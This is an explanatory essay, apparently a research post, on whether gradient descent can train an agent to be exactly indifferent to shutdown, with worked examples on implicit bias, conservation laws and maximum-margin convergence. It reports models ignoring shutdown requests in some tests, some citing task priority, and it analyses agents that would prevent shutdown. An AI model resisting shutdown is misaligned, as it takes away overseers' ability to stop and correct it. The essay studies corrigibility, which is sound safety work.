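# Why gradient descent is drawn to structure that the loss or the optimizer favors, and not to exact indifference to shutdown

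## The dispute over whether training can produce exact indifference to shutdown

In AI safety, the shutdown problem is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently (Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). One family of proposed solutions asks for exact indifference, meaning that the agent values shutting down and carrying on equally, so it would give up nothing to get one rather than the other. Critics object that training will not produce exact indifference. A defender can answer that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, often produces structure that looks exact. Critics can reply that it does so only where something in the training process favors that structure, and that nothing favors exact indifference.

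Current systems mostly stop when told to, though not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding and command-line tasks and ran 63,000 tests across seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Some continued even after verifying the request's signature. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, the model cited the task's priority as its reason. These figures measure obedience rather than indifference to shutdown, since a model could comply every time out of a strong preference for doing as it is told.

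### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. If it has n parameters, each setting of them is a point in an n-dimensional space, and training moves the network through that space to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts text.

Training starts from a random point. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes the general recipe as picking a candidate at random, trying small tweaks, keeping what helps, and repeating. For language models, the starting weights are drawn from a specified distribution. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), for example, starts each weight matrix with random entries whose standard deviation depends on the matrix's dimensions; for a square matrix 1,024 wide, it is 1/32.

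From there, each step of gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* points out that updates stop only where the gradient is zero for every parameter. Most of the dispute depends on another consequence of the formula. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component in that direction, so the step does not move the parameters that way.

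Practical training adds other influences, a common one being weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes it, for a weight matrix $W$, as $W \leftarrow W - \eta\lambda W$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives 0.1 as the standard default for $\lambda$. One setting in the first paper has $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, so a step at the full learning rate shrinks every entry by 0.06%, whether or not that reduces the loss.

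In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent whose actions earn rewards, and the loss is the negative of expected reward. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The utility function that describes a trained agent can differ from the reward used in training, because the agent need not value what the reward measured.

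### Measure zero, and why exactness could matter

An agent can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the value it puts on shutting down on the horizontal axis and the value it puts on continuing on the vertical axis. Exactly indifferent agents lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. Agents above the diagonal would rather continue, and agents below it would rather shut down. The diagonal is infinitely long but has no area, so it has measure zero. A point drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the plane could land on it, but the probability of that is zero. A strip around the diagonal, however thin, does have area.

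Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves the same fact for reward functions. If the rewards are drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability that two genuinely different courses of action tie for best is zero.

Thornley assumes that an agent never picks an option when it strictly prefers another available option. Under this assumption, a tiny preference for continuing over shutdown can have the same effect as a large one. Suppose one agent values shutdown at 100 and continuing at 100.000001, while another values shutdown at 100 and continuing at 200. Both will prevent shutdown if they can do so without giving up anything else they value.

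The size of the difference between the two values matters when resisting shutdown loses the agent some utility. Suppose an action lowers the chance of shutdown by $\delta$ but loses the agent $c$ in utility. The agent gains roughly $\delta$ times the difference, and it acts when that gain exceeds $c$. If the difference is 0.01 and the action lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.5, the gain is 0.005, so the agent would act if $c$ were 0.001 but not if it were 0.01. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the shutdown problem, concedes in a footnote that nearly equal values may suffice if manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, and that the values must be closer as that loss shrinks. So wherever tampering involves some minimum loss, safety requires only that the two values be close enough. The demand for exact equality has force only against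 agents that can find ways to interfere at almost no loss to themselves.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that training should aim for the diagonal, where an agent is exactly indifferent to shutdown. When a person asks an agent to stop, the request is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that cares about what people want has a further reason to comply. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what is in its mouth but drops it when told to. Once asked to stop, an agent like that is well below the diagonal. Its behavior survives any sufficiently small change in its values, so the target is open and has positive volume.

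Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, agrees that a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown is a good goal, but worries that training will miss it because whether an action counts as resisting depends partly on people's preferences, which are complicated. For example, an agent may try to keep running by keeping its user happy, but not by manipulating the user. A condition as simple as indifference would therefore be appealing if training could produce it.

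### The three moves

The first argument is that any small change in the relevant values destroys exact indifference. If the agent's prospects from continuing get slightly better, it prefers to continue, and if they get slightly worse, it prefers to stop. "What we want is a knife edge," Thornley writes. "We'll rarely get it." Thornley's earlier paper illustrates how rarely with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length of run. Under the conditions of one of Thornley's theorems, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

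Indifference is also hard to maintain. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which leaves it with more to lose from shutdown than before. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains utility indifference as a scheme that gives the agent, for shutting down, whatever it would have expected from carrying on. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson lists "the fragility of a knife-edge solution" among the objections to this scheme. Hudson also objects that nobody knows how to implement it in current machine learning systems.

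Neither Thornley nor Hudson concludes that the shutdown problem is hopeless. Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, meaning that the agent lacks a preference between two options even after one of them gets slightly better. Hudson takes utility indifference as a sign that building an AI that does not resist shutdown is feasible. Their remarks about knife edges are also not about gradient descent. Concluding that training will miss a knife edge requires the further assumption that training settles an agent's values roughly as the dart lands on a point in the plane.

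Gradient descent can move toward a solution that a random choice would have probability zero of picking. For example, when there is a gap between two groups of points, straight lines at a range of angles can separate them. The maximum-margin line is the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Its angle is a single value in a continuous range, so a separating line chosen at random would have probability zero of matching it. Gradient descent on the usual losses still turns the line toward that angle. *Position* (2026) cites proofs of this result for linear models and a class of deep networks, as well as experiments on small image datasets in which the margin kept growing as training continued.

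*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes two other biases. One is toward solutions with a small nuclear norm, a quantity that tends to be small for matrices of low rank (those with few independent rows). The other is toward sparse solutions, in which most of the relevant numbers are zero. A training method's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called implicit bias. Its study began with linear models like those just described, according to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026).

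These results are about classifiers and matrices, and their use against the knife-edge objection is a reconstruction of what a defender of indifference could say. Thorstad has published a related argument against a model in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In Thorstad's example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before. This is a good reason to expect learned habits to carry over to new situations, but it gives no reason to expect two values to come out exactly equal.

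Someone who makes the third move accepts all the results about margins and matrices and looks at why they hold. As a simplification, we can treat the two coordinates of the plane as the parameters themselves. If the loss rises with distance from the diagonal, each sufficiently small step shortens the distance, and training closes in on the diagonal from any starting point, even though the diagonal has no area. If the loss is the same at every distance, the gradient never points toward the diagonal, and the agent stays as far off as its random start left it, unless some other part of training moves it. Whether training leads to the diagonal therefore depends on whether the diagonal is an attractor, a set that training approaches from all, or a positive share of, nearby starting points, and zero area alone doesn't determine that.

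A property is loss-favored if moving toward it lowers the loss. It is optimizer-favored if the update rule, the way the network is parameterized, weight decay or gradient noise moves parameters toward it, even where the loss does not. It is loss-neutral if the loss is the same whether or not the model has it.

The published arguments closest to the third move are about alignment in general. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He argued that the system's goal is a free parameter of that well, and that no comparably strong well pulls the goal toward what the designers want. Soares expects that techniques that had taught an AI to allow shutdown would fail once its capabilities jumped. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*,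 Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the loss corrects a wrong belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that matches the loss on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere.

Both arguments rely on an analogy with human evolution, and both are disputed. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* includes the opposite argument, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. The third argument assumes much less, since it doesn't depend on a leap in capabilities or a view about goals in general. It needs only the following premises about one property.

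1. Training reaches a measure-zero set only if something in training pulls the parameters toward it.
2. That pull comes from the loss or from the optimizer.
3. Exact indifference to shutdown is loss-neutral.
4. The optimizer does not favor exact indifference either.

Therefore training will not produce exact indifference to shutdown.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is close to true by definition, given how much "optimizer" covers. Premise 1 has an exception in invariant sets, which training cannot leave once it is inside them. A designer who deliberately starts a network in one gets exact structure even if nothing pulls training toward it, although a random start from a continuous distribution will not land in an invariant set of measure zero. The dispute is mainly about premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 depends on what the designers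 reward, and they might find a way to reward indifference. Premise 4 would be doubtful if training favored networks that leave things out, because a network that computes nothing about shutdown cannot assign it a separate value.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Thornley and Hudson supply the knife edge, the work on implicit bias supplies the mathematics, and Soares and Yudkowsky supply the contrast between what training corrects and what it leaves free. Yudkowsky would probably find premise 3 too mild. *AGI Ruin* also claims that willingness to accept shutdown runs counter to the habits that make a system generally capable, so a designer who trains for it is working against those habits. If that is right, training for competence pushes agents off the diagonal, toward continuing. This would strengthen the case for the conclusion but make premise 3, as written, false.

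## What makes a measure-zero set an attractor

Premise 1 is that training reaches a measure-zero set only if something in training pulls the parameters toward it. For gradient descent with small steps, most of this follows from a lemma in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses the lemma to show that training does not get stuck at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction.

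### What one step does to volume

The lemma needs a smooth loss with a limit on how sharply it curves. Write $\kappa$ for the largest curvature, so that moving the parameters a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $\kappa r$. The lemma applies when the step size $\eta$ is below $1/\kappa$. Suppose that two starting points, $\theta$ and $\phi$, land on the same point after one step. Then

$$\theta - \phi = \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\phi)).$$

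The right-hand side has length at most $\eta\kappa$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\phi$, so that distance is at most $\eta\kappa$ times itself. Since $\eta\kappa$ is less than 1, the distance must be zero, which means that steps this small never take two different points to the same point.

Lee and colleagues also show that every point has some starting point that leads to it in one step, and that the map back to that starting point is smooth. A step therefore stretches or squeezes parameter space like a block of rubber. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, it multiplies small lengths by $1-\eta\lambda$. This factor may be tiny but is never zero, so a region with positive volume still has positive volume after the step.

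For any measure-zero set, the starting points that land in it after one step also form a measure-zero set, since otherwise the step would have flattened a region with positive volume. The same holds for any number of steps, and a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. So a network that starts at a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of ever landing in the set, though it can approach the set in the limit.

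Having zero volume is no obstacle to being a limit. Lee and colleagues give the example

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac14 y^4 - \tfrac12 y^2,$$

whose gradient vanishes at a saddle, $(0,0)$, and at two minima, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each of these is a single point with no area. Starts on the x-axis converge to the saddle, and every other start that converges goes to one of the minima. A random start therefore has probability zero of ending up at the saddle, while each minimum draws in a whole region of starts. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result about saddles to losses whose saddles form continuous families.

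So the structure that defenders of indifference point to looks exact but never quite is. After any finite amount of training with small steps, a randomly initialized classifier is only close to the maximum-margin line. The dispute depends on whether the distance to the target keeps shrinking.

### When the lemma fails

The condition on the step size matters. On the quadratic loss $\tfrac12\kappa x^2$, the gradient is $\kappa x$, so a step size of exactly $1/\kappa$ takes every starting point to the minimum in one step, since $x - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\kappa x = 0$.

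The collapse can even happen at a point that the loss does not favor. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks with Piecewise Analytic Activations* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) plots a loss that equals $\theta^2$ outside the interval from −2 to 2 and $0.5\theta^4 - 3\theta^2 + 8$ inside it. With a step size of 0.5, every start outside the interval jumps to $\theta = 0$ in one step. This point is a local maximum of the loss, but the gradient there is zero, so training stays there. With half the step size, the same starts spread out over an interval instead.

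So premise 1 is false for some step sizes, but Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that these are rare. For almost every step size, the starting points that land in a given measure-zero set also form a measure-zero set. Their theorem does not need the limit on curvature, which they say almost never holds for neural networks, and it covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a random sample of the data, and for schedules that change the step size during training. Language models are residual networks, in which layers add their output to their input, and they expect extending the theorem to such networks to need only routine extra work. The theorem covers only gradient steps. A training method that also sets every small weight to exactly zero deliberately moves regions of positive volume into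 a measure-zero set.

Another gap between the lemma and exact indifference is that the previous section drew indifference as a diagonal in a plane of values, but training moves parameters. A condition with zero area in the plane could have positive volume in parameter space, though this usually doesn't happen for smooth networks. If the difference between the two values is an analytic function of the parameters (one that a power series describes around every point) and is not constant, it equals zero only on a measure-zero set.

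Exact indifference can occupy more than a measure-zero set in networks with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If an agent computed the whole difference between continuing and shutting down through one such unit, and the unit were off in a given situation, the difference would be exactly zero and would stay zero under any small change to the parameters. The parameters that produce exact indifference in that situation would then include a region with positive volume, and a random initialization could land in it. This requires the entire difference to pass through units that are off, and it requires units with a flat region, which the smooth GELU and SiLU functions common in current language models do not have.

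### Measuring pull by distance

Let $q$ be a number that is zero exactly when the model has some property. For exact indifference, $q$ is the value of continuing minus the value of shutting down, and its size measures how far the model is from indifference.

A property is *loss-favored* if, near $q=0$, moving $q$ toward zero while holding the rest of the model's behavior fixed lowers the loss. It is *loss-neutral* if the same change does not affect the loss. It is *optimizer-favored* if something other than the loss, such as weight decay or the network's parameterization, moves $q$ toward zero from a positive fraction of nearby starting points.

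A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows the difference. Let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12 (a-1)^2,$$

and suppose that we would like both $a=1$ and $b=0$. Each target is a line in the plane, so each has measure zero. With a step size of 0.1, the update for $a$ is $a \leftarrow a - 0.1(a-1)$, which multiplies the error $a-1$ by 0.9. After 100 steps the error is about 0.003% of what it was, wherever $a$ began. The gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so $b$ never moves. If $b$ starts as a draw from a standard normal distribution, it lies within 0.01 of zero with probability of about 0.8%, both before training and after a million steps. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 lowers the probability to about 0.08%.

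Adding weight decay with a strength of 0.1 changes this. Each step now multiplies $b$ by 0.99, and after 500 steps about 87% of starts have $b$ within 0.01 of zero. $b=0$ is still loss-neutral, but the optimizer now favors it. The optimizer can also keep a parameter from reaching the value that the loss favors. Weight decay pulls $a$ down while the loss pulls it up toward 1, so $a$ settles at about 0.909.

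Suppose instead that the target is $b=3$. Weight decay still takes $b$ to zero, so if $b$ starts slightly above 3, it passes 3 and keeps falling. The table follows one run that starts at $a=0$ and $b=1$.

| Distance from the target | At the start | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, target 1, no weight decay | 1 | 0.00003 | below $10^{-22}$ |
| $b$, target 0, no weight decay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
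| $b$, target 0, weight decay | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| $b$, target 3, weight decay | 2 | 2.63 | 2.99 |

Exact indifference can look like either of the last two rows. Suppose training on some task fixes the value of continuing at 3, and the value of shutting down is a separate parameter $b$ that does not appear in the loss. Indifference then means $b=3$, but weight decay pulls $b$ toward zero. If the network instead stores the value of continuing in one parameter and the *difference* between the two values in another, indifference means the second parameter is zero, and weight decay pulls it there. The agent's possible values are the same in both cases, and only the coordinates differ. Premise 4, that the optimizer does not favor indifference, therefore depends on how real networks represent these values and cannot be established from the definitions alone.

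### More weights than data

Gradient descent can pick out an exact-looking solution with no penalty in the loss. The best-known case is least squares with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) only if it starts from a suitable point, a condition that textbooks often leave out.

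Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, use a dataset small enough to do by hand. There is one input, $(1,2)$, with the target output 1, and the model has two weights. A perfect fit needs $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, which is a whole line of solutions. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 1)\,(1,2).$$

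Whatever the error is, the gradient points along $(1,2)$, so training can only move the weights along that direction. It never changes their component along $(2,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the data.

From $(0,0)$, gradient descent goes to $(0.2, 0.4)$, the solution with the smallest norm. From $(1,1)$, it goes to $(0.6, 0.2)$, which fits the data just as well but has a norm of 0.63 instead of 0.45. In the second run, $2w_1 - w_2$ is 1 at both the start and the end. Gunasekar and colleagues show that, in general, gradient descent that fits the data converges to the solution closest to where it began. Training on randomly chosen examples does not change this, because each example's gradient is a multiple of that example and so lies in the directions that the data span.

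*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the minimum-norm result for weights that start at zero. In the proof, these weights start with no component orthogonal to the data, and the gradient never adds one. The weights with no such component form an invariant set, which is the exception to premise 1 mentioned earlier. A random start is outside this set, and plain gradient descent doesn't bring the weights any closer to it.

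With more parameters, the part that never moves can be large. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call it the frozen subspace. In their linear model, the error in each direction of weight space decays at a rate proportional to how much the inputs vary along that direction. Where the inputs do not vary, the weight keeps its initial value. With half as many examples as weights, half the directions are frozen. Random starting weights then add to the error on new data in proportion to their variance, and longer training does not remove this error.

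Adding a pull toward small weights removes the dependence on the initial weights. *Minnorm training* (2018) tests an algorithm that minimizes the norm of the weights as well as the loss. The algorithm shrinks the weights in the frozen directions and reaches the same test error whatever the scale of the initial weights, while the test error of ordinary gradient descent depends on that scale. Zhao gives the corresponding result for ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared norm. The penalized problem has a single best solution, which approaches the minimum-norm fit as the penalty goes to zero.

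So a defender of indifference who cites minimum-norm solutions is relying on either a deliberately chosen starting point or an added pull toward small norms. A version of the defense still works in practice, because weights that start very close to zero end very close to the minimum norm, since the frozen part stays as small as it began. The equivalent for indifference would be to start training with an agent that is already almost indifferent and ensure that training doesn't change it in the relevant directions.

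### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

In least squares the frozen directions are straight lines, and networks with several layers have curved versions of them. The mathematics is easiest for gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows as the step size goes to zero. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) prove that a smooth quantity keeps its starting value along gradient flow, whatever the training data, exactly when its gradient is at right angles to every gradient that training data could produce.

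Their simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$. The loss depends only on the product $uv$. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that product, gradient flow moves $u$ at the rate $-gv$ and $v$ at the rate $-gu$, and so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2 - v^2) = -2guv + 2guv = 0.$$

The network is balanced when $u^2 = v^2$. Balance is loss-neutral, because doubling $u$ and halving $v$ leaves the product unchanged. Like exact indifference, it is a very simple condition, a single equation between two numbers. Yet gradient flow does not move the network toward it. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ and the flow starts at $u=2$, $v=1$, where $u^2-v^2=3$. It ends near $u=1.82$, $v=0.55$, where the difference is still 3, even though the balanced solution $u=v=1$ fits equally well.

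Finite steps break the law slightly. Working through the algebra for one step of gradient descent gives

$$u^2 - v^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta^2 g^2)\,(u^2 - v^2),$$

so each step brings the network a little closer to balance. But $g$ goes to zero as the model fits the data, and the shrinking dies out with it. With a step size of 0.1, the difference in the example falls from 3 to about 2.96 and stays there. For an attractor, it isn't enough that the distance falls at every step, since the reductions also have to add up to the whole distance. They can do so if noise in the gradient keeps $g$ away from zero, which is one way that an optimizer can favor a property.

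Weight decay makes the distance go to zero too. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows how decay rescales every conserved quantity. In the example, $u^2-v^2$ shrinks exponentially, twice as fast as decay shrinks each weight. Balance then becomes an attractor, though it is no better for the loss than before. But if a schedule cuts the learning rate quickly enough, the total decay is limited, and $u^2-v^2$ levels off at a nonzero fraction of its initial size.

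Some building blocks of current language models also have such laws. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) works out all the conserved quantities for several of them, one layer at a time. In a SwiGLU layer, which multiplies two sets of signals together, the difference between the squared norms of each hidden unit's outgoing weights and one set of its incoming weights stays constant. Attention layers conserve similar differences between pairs of weight matrices, but layers with the GELU function have no conserved quantities.

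Experiments suggest that the laws are good approximations for ordinary gradient descent. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) trained a three-layer network to recognize handwritten digits and found the quantities almost perfectly conserved even at fairly large step sizes, with noticeable drift only when the steps were nearly large enough to make training unstable. Tran and colleagues trained language and vision models with ten random seeds per setting and found that the drift grew in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the step size, as theory predicts.

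These conservation laws apply less well to the way developers train large models. *Keep the Momentum* also found that momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, weakens conservation. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. For a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient, Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically and found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks, except with a single unit, where $|u|-|v|$ is conserved instead of $u^2-v^2$. So we should not expect every loss-neutral quantity in a large model to keep its initial value.

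### Movement without a target

A quantity that is free to move may still have no particular place to go. In the two-parameter example, $b$ had a parameter to itself, but a real network uses the same parameters for many things, so reducing the loss on one task changes its behavior elsewhere. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes a quantity $q$ by

$$\Delta q \approx -\eta\, \nabla q \cdot \nabla L.$$

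The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses a more detailed version of this formula to follow how training on one example changes a network's predictions on another. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, one update on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changed its answer for a 0.

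Such side effects can move a model toward or away from a loss-neutral target. For example, keep the loss $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and let $q = b + \tfrac12 a$. The target $q=0$ is loss-neutral because changing $b$ can give $q$ any value without affecting the loss. Start with $a=0$ and a random $b$. As training takes $a$ from 0 to 1, it raises $q$ by 0.5. A model that starts at $q=-0.4$ ends at 0.1, closer to the target, and one that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.8, farther away. Training shifts every model's $q$ by the same amount, so the values stay as spread out as before. The probability of ending within 0.01 of the target is about 0.7%, compared with 0.8% at the start.

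For the target to be an attractor, the shift would have to lower $q$ when it is positive and raise it when it is negative. For shutdown, side effects of training would have to lower the value of continuing relative to shutdown in agents that prefer to continue, and raise it in agents that prefer to shut down. There is no obvious reason why training on other tasks would do this.

Training would drive $q$ to zero in one arrangement, where $q$ is a product, $q = ab$, and the loss is $\tfrac12 a^2$. Training drives $a$ to zero, so $q$ also goes to zero from every start, although for any fixed nonzero $a$ the loss is the same whatever $q$ is. In a network, $a$ corresponds to a shared feature that training switches off, and everything computed from it vanishes too. By the definitions above, $q=0$ is then optimizer-favored, because the pull comes from how the network is parameterized. An agent could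 drift toward indifference this way if its preference about shutdown depended entirely on a feature that training suppressed for other reasons.

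## Structure the loss favors: maximum margin

The maximum-margin classifier is the best example for a defender of indifference, because mathematicians have worked out how gradient descent approaches it and how fast. Gradient descent approaches it mainly because of the loss, while the optimizer determines how the margin is measured.

### A dataset small enough to solve

A linear classifier multiplies an input $x$ by a vector of weights $w$ and outputs "positive" when $w \cdot x$ is above zero and "negative" when it is below. A dataset is linearly separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Suppose the data are two positive examples, at $(2,0)$ and $(3,3)$, and a negative one at $(0,-1)$. A negative example at $x$ imposes the same condition on $w$ as a positive example at $-x$, so we can replace the negative example with a positive one at $(0,1)$. The classifier then gets all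 three right whenever both weights are positive, so the directions that work for $w$ span a quarter-turn.

An example's margin is $w \cdot x$ divided by the length of $w$. For a correctly classified example, this is its distance from the separating line. The classifier's margin is the smallest of these distances, and the maximum-margin separator makes it as large as possible. Here the margins of $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are proportional to $2w_1$ and $w_2$. Turning $w$ to raise one lowers the other, so the best direction makes them equal, with $w_2 = 2w_1$. That direction is 63.4° from the horizontal and puts both examples 0.89 from the line. These two are the support vectors, the examples closest to the line. The example at $(3,3)$ is 4.02 away and does not affect the best direction.

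With the exponential loss, each example contributes $e^{-w\cdot x}$:

$$L(w) = e^{-2w_1} + e^{-w_2} + e^{-3w_1-3w_2}.$$

The more common logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$, is almost identical once $w \cdot x$ is large.

This loss has no minimum at any finite $w$, because every term is positive and doubling a $w$ that separates the data shrinks all three. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps drives such a loss to zero, which requires the weights to grow without bound.

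As the weights grow, the examples closest to the line come to dominate the gradient. Each step moves $w$ along a sum of the examples, each multiplied by its own $e^{-w\cdot x}$. At $w=(0,0)$ all three multipliers are 1, and $(3,3)$ has the most influence because it is the longest. By $w=(3, 4.6)$, the multipliers are about 0.0025 and 0.01 for the two support vectors and about $10^{-10}$ for $(3,3)$. From then on, only the support vectors noticeably affect the line's direction.

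The two support vectors turn $w$ toward the direction in which their margins are equal. If $w_2$ is well below $2w_1$, then $(0,1)$ is the closest example and has by far the larger multiplier, so training mostly raises $w_2$. If $w_2$ is well above $2w_1$, training mostly raises $w_1$. The multipliers also determine how fast $w$ grows. Let $\hat w = (\tfrac12, 1)$, which points in the maximum-margin direction and gives $\hat w \cdot x = 1$ for both support vectors. If $w$ is roughly $\hat w \log t$ at time $t$, each support vector's multiplier is roughly $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$, and adding up steps of size $1/t$ gives $\log t$ again. The multiplier of $(3,3)$ falls faster, as $t^{-4.5}$.

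Soudry and colleagues prove the general result. For every linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size,

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where the leftover $\rho(t)$ stays bounded except on a measure-zero set of datasets, and even there it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. Dividing by the length of $w$ leaves an error in direction of order $1/\log t$.

### How slowly the error shrinks

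Without the example at $(3,3)$, gradient flow from the origin has the exact solution $w_1 = \tfrac12\log(1+4t)$ and $w_2 = \log(1+t)$, where $t$ corresponds to the number of steps times the step size.

| Time $t$ | Loss | Length of $w$ | Degrees from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 0.012 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| $10^4$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| $10^8$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 20.9 | 1.7 |
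| $10^{16}$ | $1.2\times10^{-16}$ | 41.5 | 0.9 |

Each row squares the training time of the row above it, which only about halves the error. With a step size of 0.1 and a million steps per second, the last row would take about 3,000 years. The loss falls much faster than the error, roughly as $1/t$, so a training run can look finished while the line is still several degrees off.

Other step-size schedules are faster. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if the steps grow as the gradient shrinks, the gap between the current margin and the maximum margin falls as $\log t/\sqrt t$. Later methods shrink the gap faster, to order $1/t$ and $\log t/t^2$. But at all of these rates, the gap reaches zero only in the limit.

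Part of the convergence comes from dilution. Suppose the inputs have another feature that is zero in every training example. As in least squares, training never changes the weight on that feature, so a weight that starts at 0.5 stays there. The maximum-margin separator gives the feature zero weight, but the direction of $w$ still converges to the separator's because the other weights grow until 0.5 is small beside them. At $t=10^8$, the leftover weight tilts $w$ by only 1.4°. A preference about shutdown that was diluted like this would keep its sign, so an agent that could resist shutdown without giving anything up would still act on it.

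### Whether the loss favors the maximum margin

A defender could object that the loss doesn't favor this target. Every separating direction can bring the loss as close to zero as we like if the weights are large enough. In that sense the directions are all equally good, yet gradient descent still picks one.

But the weights stay finite during training, and at any finite length the loss depends on the direction of $w$. If $w$ has length 10, the loss in the example is about 3 times as high at 45° as at the maximum-margin angle of 63.4°. At length 20 it is 21 times as high, and at length 40 about 900 times. Turning toward a larger margin therefore lowers the loss by a factor that grows as $w$ gets longer during training.

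The loss does not favor exactly the maximum margin at finite length, though. At length 10.6, the direction with the lowest loss is 3.0° short of the maximum-margin direction, and gradient flow is 3.3° short. So most of the error in the table's second row is there because the best direction for weights of that length is itself short of the maximum margin. That direction moves toward the maximum margin as the weights grow, but weight decay stops the growth. Soudry and colleagues note that minimizing the loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights generally does not give a maximum-margin solution. If the penalty held the length at 10 in the example, the line would settle about 3.2° away from the maximum-margin direction.

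The result also depends on how fast the loss falls for examples the classifier already gets right by a wide margin. Nacson and colleagues show that gradient descent still finds the maximum margin for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of $w \cdot x$, but not for losses that fall like a power. Suppose each of the two support vectors contributes $1/(w\cdot x)$ instead of $e^{-w\cdot x}$. Gradient flow then gives $w_1^3 \approx 3t/2$ and $w_2^3 \approx 3t$, so $w_2/w_1$ approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26, instead of 2. The line still converges, but to an angle almost 12° from the maximum-margin one, because the loss falls too slowly for the example closer to the line to dominate the gradient and even out the margins.

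The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - w\cdot x)$, is closer to the case of indifference because it is zero once $w \cdot x$ is at least 1 for every example. In the example, any $w$ with $w_1 \ge \tfrac12$ and $w_2 \ge 1$ has zero loss and zero gradient, so a classifier that starts at $(3,1)$ stays there. Nacson and colleagues note that without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent on the hinge loss typically stops at a solution that depends on where it started. The data and the model are the same as before, and the maximum-margin direction is just as simple to describe, but nothing moves the line toward that direction once every example is far enough from the line.

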